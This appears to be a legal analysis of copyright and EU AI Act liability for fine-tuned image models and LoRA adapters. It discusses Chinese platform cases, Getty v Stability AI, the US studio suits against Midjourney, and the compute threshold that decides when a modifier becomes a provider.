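In a Shanghai case summarized in Hogan Lovells' *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, a user named Li trained a LoRA adapter on pictures of Medusa, a character from the series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and published it on an image platform, where other people could use it to draw her. On November 3, 2025, the Shanghai Jinshan District People's Court held that Li had infringed copyright by copying the character during training and use, and by spreading the material online. Li had to pay 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000, according to press coverage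 collected in *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025).

The shoe company would have a weak defence, because it picked the stills, ran the job for profit and published the results. Its defence would be stronger if it had trained only on its own fifteen photographs and the base model had produced a famous hero unprompted. The company would then have copied no one else's work in training, but publishing the picture could still infringe. An employee who checks every picture will probably recognise a famous character, but probably not a little-known illustrator's work.

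### The platform that ran the training

Chinese courts have reached three different results for platforms:

| Court | Date | What the platform did | Result for the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou Internet Court | February 2024 | Generated pictures with a model it had not trained | Liable for direct infringement |
| Hangzhou Internet Court, upheld on appeal | September and December 2024 | Let users train and share adapters | Liable for contributory infringement |
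| Shanghai Jinshan District People's Court | November 2025 | Let users train and share adapters | Not liable |

The first two cases concerned Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In the Guangzhou case, the service argued that it was not responsible for training the model, as LegalTech Talk's *Chinese Court Takes on First Copyright Case Against Generative AI Platform* reports. The court still held the service directly liable, reasoning that its system had generated the infringing pictures autonomously, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

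The Hangzhou case is closer to fine-tuning on demand. Users uploaded Ultraman pictures, chose a base model, adjusted the settings and trained an adapter, as Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes. The platform argued that it was only a neutral tool. Hogan Lovells sets out why the court disagreed:

- Ultraman is so well known that the infringement was obvious, and the platform recommended Ultraman adapters on its home page.
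- An adapter reproduces the character reliably, while an ordinary model's output is much less predictable.
- The platform earned money from memberships and points, and rewarded users for publishing adapters.
- Its user agreement said it would not review uploads, and it began blocking Ultraman content only after the lawsuit had started.

The platform had to delete the infringing pictures and adapters and pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), a tenth of what the rights owner asked for.

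The point about reliability matters most to tuning services, because reliability is what their customers pay for. A base model may occasionally draw Ultraman well, but an adapter trained on images of him should do so nearly every time. The court concluded that a company offering this much precision should have foreseen infringement.

The Shanghai case involved the same technology, but this platform had warned users, run a complaint and review procedure, removed the infringing adapters promptly and updated its screening. These steps cost little compared with a lawsuit, although the sums in both cases were so small that they would matter little to a large platform.

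Responsibility for a private adapter is harder to judge. If the shoe company keeps its cartoon adapter to itself, the platform isn't promoting it to anyone, and the studio can't complain until the advertisements appear. The platform could still recognise a famous hero in the uploaded stills, and under the Hangzhou court's reasoning it might have to check for one. But the court's other points, such as the recommendations on the home page, would not apply.

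None of these rulings binds courts elsewhere, and American law may be moving in the platforms' favour. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court limited contributory copyright liability for internet service providers, a decision that Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026) lists among the year's most important. Midjourney, a closed image service, then cited the decision to try to narrow a lawsuit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied in August that companies can still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement. Even on the studios' reading, a platform seems fairly safe if it only rents out a general training tool, but not if it advertises Ultraman adapters.

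### Are the weights themselves a copy?

The model maker and the library never saw the twenty stills, but the studio could have a claim against them if the base model learned to depict the hero from unlicensed pictures, especially if the model's weights count as a copy of those pictures.

The leading English case is *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, objected to the use of its pictures in training Stable Diffusion. By the trial it had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped its claims about training and generated images, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported and distributed.

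Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed copyright. It didn't argue that they contained its photographs. The High Court rejected Getty's argument on November 4, 2025. The judge accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a file, as Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* explains. But an infringing copy has to be a copy, and according to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), the evidence showed that the weights had never contained or stored Getty's works.

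The judgment therefore helps companies that distribute weights in the UK, but it doesn't settle whether training a model there on unlicensed pictures is legal. The judge had wording added to the court order to make clear that she had not ruled on that question, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. She also found some trade mark infringement and refused Stability AI permission to appeal against that finding. Getty was given permission to appeal on copyright, and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

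A win for Getty would hurt open models most. As Taylor Wessing (2026) points out, the weights enter the UK only when somebody downloads them. The web version uses weights that stay on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe. A model maker could then avoid liability by keeping its weights on foreign servers, while libraries and platforms with copies in the UK would be at risk. They would be liable for this kind of infringement only if they knew, or had reason to believe, that the copy was infringing.

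The High Court's reasoning may not protect an adapter as well as it protects a base model. Stable Diffusion's training used a huge number of pictures, most of them only a few times. Training an adapter on twenty stills repeats each one many times, and Wu and colleagues have recovered training pictures from models tuned in this way. If a studio's expert did the same with the hero adapter, a court could find that the adapter contains copies, without disagreeing with the Getty judgment.

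### The American cases against image services

In the United States, the main dispute is about training, and the courts have not yet decided it for the large image services. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The studios object that Midjourney can draw characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. *Midjourney* (Syzov, 2026) reports that the company relies on fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying. Whether fair use applies depends partly on the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original.

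The two sides were still gathering evidence in late 2026. On September 29, a magistrate judge approved an agreed procedure that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The studios will then be able to search the data for their own films. Midjourney wants the studios to reveal how they use AI internally, according to Grant's *Midjourney strikes back* (2026). It hopes to show that training on unlicensed material is customary even in Hollywood.

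A newer case is closer to the shoe company's business because it involves product photographs rather than cartoon heroes. The car photography company Evox accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training on at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

Two cases about text may influence the image cases. In one, a US appeals court on September 29, 2026, upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on Westlaw material (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). Ross competed directly with Westlaw's owner, which also sells legal research. An image model that can draw anything competes less directly with any single film, although the studios will argue that it competes with their licensed pictures.

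In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Google both makes and runs Gemini, so even if the court agrees, it may still be unclear whether the model maker or the platform is liable when they are separate companies.

Running the same prompts on FLUX with and without the adapter would help show who is responsible for the hero advertisements. If the hero appears only with the adapter, the likeness came from the twenty stills, and the studio has a much weaker case against FLUX's maker, Black Forest Labs. If the base model also draws him, the studio has a reason to ask what the company trained it on.

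### When a modifier becomes the provider under the AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from copyright. A model's "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, a provider has to

- keep technical documentation for the authorities,
- give information to companies that build on the model,
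- have a policy for complying with copyright law,
- publish a summary of the training data, and
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

An image model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of an unnamed image model with a billion weights, whose training took about that many.

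The Act doesn't specify when fine-tuning makes someone else the provider, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes. The Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The practical indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a systemic-risk model.

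For a typical tuning job, the amount of computation can be estimated with a formula that the Commission gives for language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of weights and D the number of tokens processed in training. FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion weights. Assume that each step uses one picture and that a picture takes up 4,096 tokens, as a 1024 by 1024 picture does in FLUX.2 klein. A job of 1,000 steps then processes 4,096,000 tokens:

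C ≈ 6 × 5,600,000,000 × 4,096,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 240,000 times the compute the job uses. The formula only roughly fits image models, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Even with 3,000 steps and four pictures per step, the job would be about 20,000 times too small to reach that figure.

The gap is even wider for Z-Image, which took 314,000 hours of processor time to train on H800s. The Commission's other method multiplies processor time by peak speed and by the share of that speed achieved. With the Commission's values for Nvidia's similar H100 (989 trillion operations a second, half of them achieved), this gives about 5.6 × 10²³ operations for Z-Image. The shoe company would have to run its job roughly 1.3 million times to reach a third of that.

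Crossing even the lower threshold of 3.3 × 10²² would take about 18,700 hours on an H100, or around $47,000 at $2.50 an hour. A business that retrains a model on millions of its own pictures could spend that much, but a $2 job ordered through a web form falls far below the threshold. Retraining every weight, as DreamBooth does, makes little difference, because the formula is based on the amount of computation, not the number of weights changed.

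If someone crosses the threshold, their duties cover only the modification. The new provider must document its changes and its own training data, but doesn't have to reconstruct what the original maker did.

It can also be unclear who the modifier is, though the answer has no practical effect for jobs of this size. The customer chooses the pictures, but the platform runs the job. The Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor, for example when a customer tunes a model through an API. A Firefly custom model never leaves Adobe's servers, so Adobe might count as modifying its own model. The shoe company is more likely to count as the modifier of a FLUX adapter that it can download.

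### Is computation the right thing to measure?

Computation is a useful measure because a company that knows the model's size and the planned number of steps can estimate it in a minute, before training starts, using the sum above. A test based on behaviour would require experiments and leave room for dispute. The threshold is also relative, so it treats small and large models alike. Training on the same pictures takes more computation on a larger model, but the threshold rises too.

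The Commission also argues that a large amount of computation usually means a lot of new training data. That is a good reason to require a copyright policy and a data summary. Regulators don't need a published summary to understand how an adapter was trained on twenty stills. If every adapter counted as a new general-purpose model, thousands of hobbyists would have to write documentation that hardly anyone would read.

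The main objection is that the amount of computation used is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. Kim and colleagues found that a short tuning job on harmless pictures can weaken a model's safeguards. Training an adapter that can put a real woman's face into any scene also takes very little computation. Both changes matter far more to the people affected than many changes that use a thousand times the computation.

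The one-third computation threshold is also hard to apply to merged models. Blending two models takes almost no new training, yet the result can differ a great deal from either parent. For systemic-risk models, the Commission adds up the computation behind all the weights that went into a merge. For ordinary models, it counts the computation that "directly" contributed to updating the weights. Merging two models trained with equal amounts of computation would easily exceed a third of the original under the first method, but might count as almost nothing under the second. The guidelines don't make clear which method applies to a merge of two ordinary image models.

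The one-third test is only an indicator, so the Commission could in principle decide that a small fine-tuning job had changed a model significantly, though it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

Computation seems a reasonable measure for the duties it triggers, which mostly concern documentation, but it would be a poor one for deciding who must prevent harm. A data summary for the celebrity adapters on Civitai would not have helped the people they depict. Laws on publishing or creating such images, and duties on the services that generate them, protect those people better. There is still a gap when tuning weakens a safeguard, because the customer doesn't have to test for this and the model maker may never learn that the tuning took place.

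### Duties that apply without any tuning

The other parties' duties under the Act don't depend on how much computation the tuning took:

| Party | Likely role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Provider of the model | The provider's duties listed above |
| Hugging Face | Host of a model that somebody else uploaded | None of the provider's duties for that model |
| The platform | Provider of an image-generating system | Mark pictures as AI-generated in a form that software can read |
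| The shoe company | User, or "deployer", of the system | Tell viewers when a picture counts as a deepfake |

Makers of open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a data summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for this exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or is free only below a certain scale of use. The smaller FLUX.2 klein model may be exempt because its Apache 2.0 licence should satisfy the licence condition, but the larger one is not.

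A platform can also become a model's provider without training anything. If a maker outside Europe clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, but a platform builds the model into its service and sells that service there anyway, the Commission would treat the platform as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Platforms that host many foreign models should therefore check the licences for such exclusions.

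The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but none of the changes described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects the rule for modifiers. Under the amendments, the marking duty and the ban on nudifying tools start on December 2, 2026. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2, and its AI Office sent them its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mayer Brown gives 2026 dates for the Commission's guidelines, but the Commission's own page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dates them July 18, 2025.

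The deepfake rule may apply even to the shoe company's catalogue. The Act's definition covers realistic pictures of existing objects and places as well as people, if viewers would wrongly take them for authentic. A picture of a real shoe on a wet pavement where it was never photographed could qualify. Mayer Brown adds that the context and the audience's expectations matter, and catalogue shoppers probably expect photographs. A short label would be a simple precaution. The picture of the cartoon hero infringes copyright but may not need a label, because nobody would mistake him for a real person.

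### What a contract can change

The company and the platform can agree on which of them ultimately pays, but the studio is not a party to their contract and can still sue either one. In the Hangzhou case, the platform cited the disclaimers in its user agreement but still lost, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*.

The first clause to check is the upload warranty, in which the customer promises that it has the rights to its training pictures. If the shoe company makes that promise about the twenty stills and the studio wins money from the platform, the platform may be able to recover that money from the company. The promise could be false even for the fifteen shoe photographs, since a freelance photographer may still own the copyright in them.

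The contract should also state who owns the adapter and who may use it, because copyright may not settle this. The Shanghai court held that the Medusa adapter was not a protected work because Li had not put enough creative effort into it. If other courts agree, a customer whose adapter leaks may have to rely on the contract or on trade secret law. A clause giving the customer ownership is also of limited use if the platform keeps the only copy of the file.

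The third clause is the indemnity, a promise by the platform or model maker to cover copyright claims against the customer. Its value to a customer who tunes a model depends on whether it still applies afterward. A provider that trained its own base model, as Adobe did, knows what data went into it and can judge the risk. It knows much less about a customer's uploads, so it has good reason to exclude claims arising from them. A platform that hosts an open model is in a weaker position because it didn't choose the base model's training data either, and Apache 2.0 provides the model without a warranty. If the platform promises to cover claims, it probably bears that risk alone.

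An exclusion for customer uploads would leave the shoe company without cover for the hero advertisements, which is fair. The exclusion becomes a problem if it applies to every picture from a tuned model, even when the infringing part came from the base model. Before training, the company should ask how far the exclusion extends. It should also keep its prompts, settings and training pictures so that it can repeat the test with and without the adapter.
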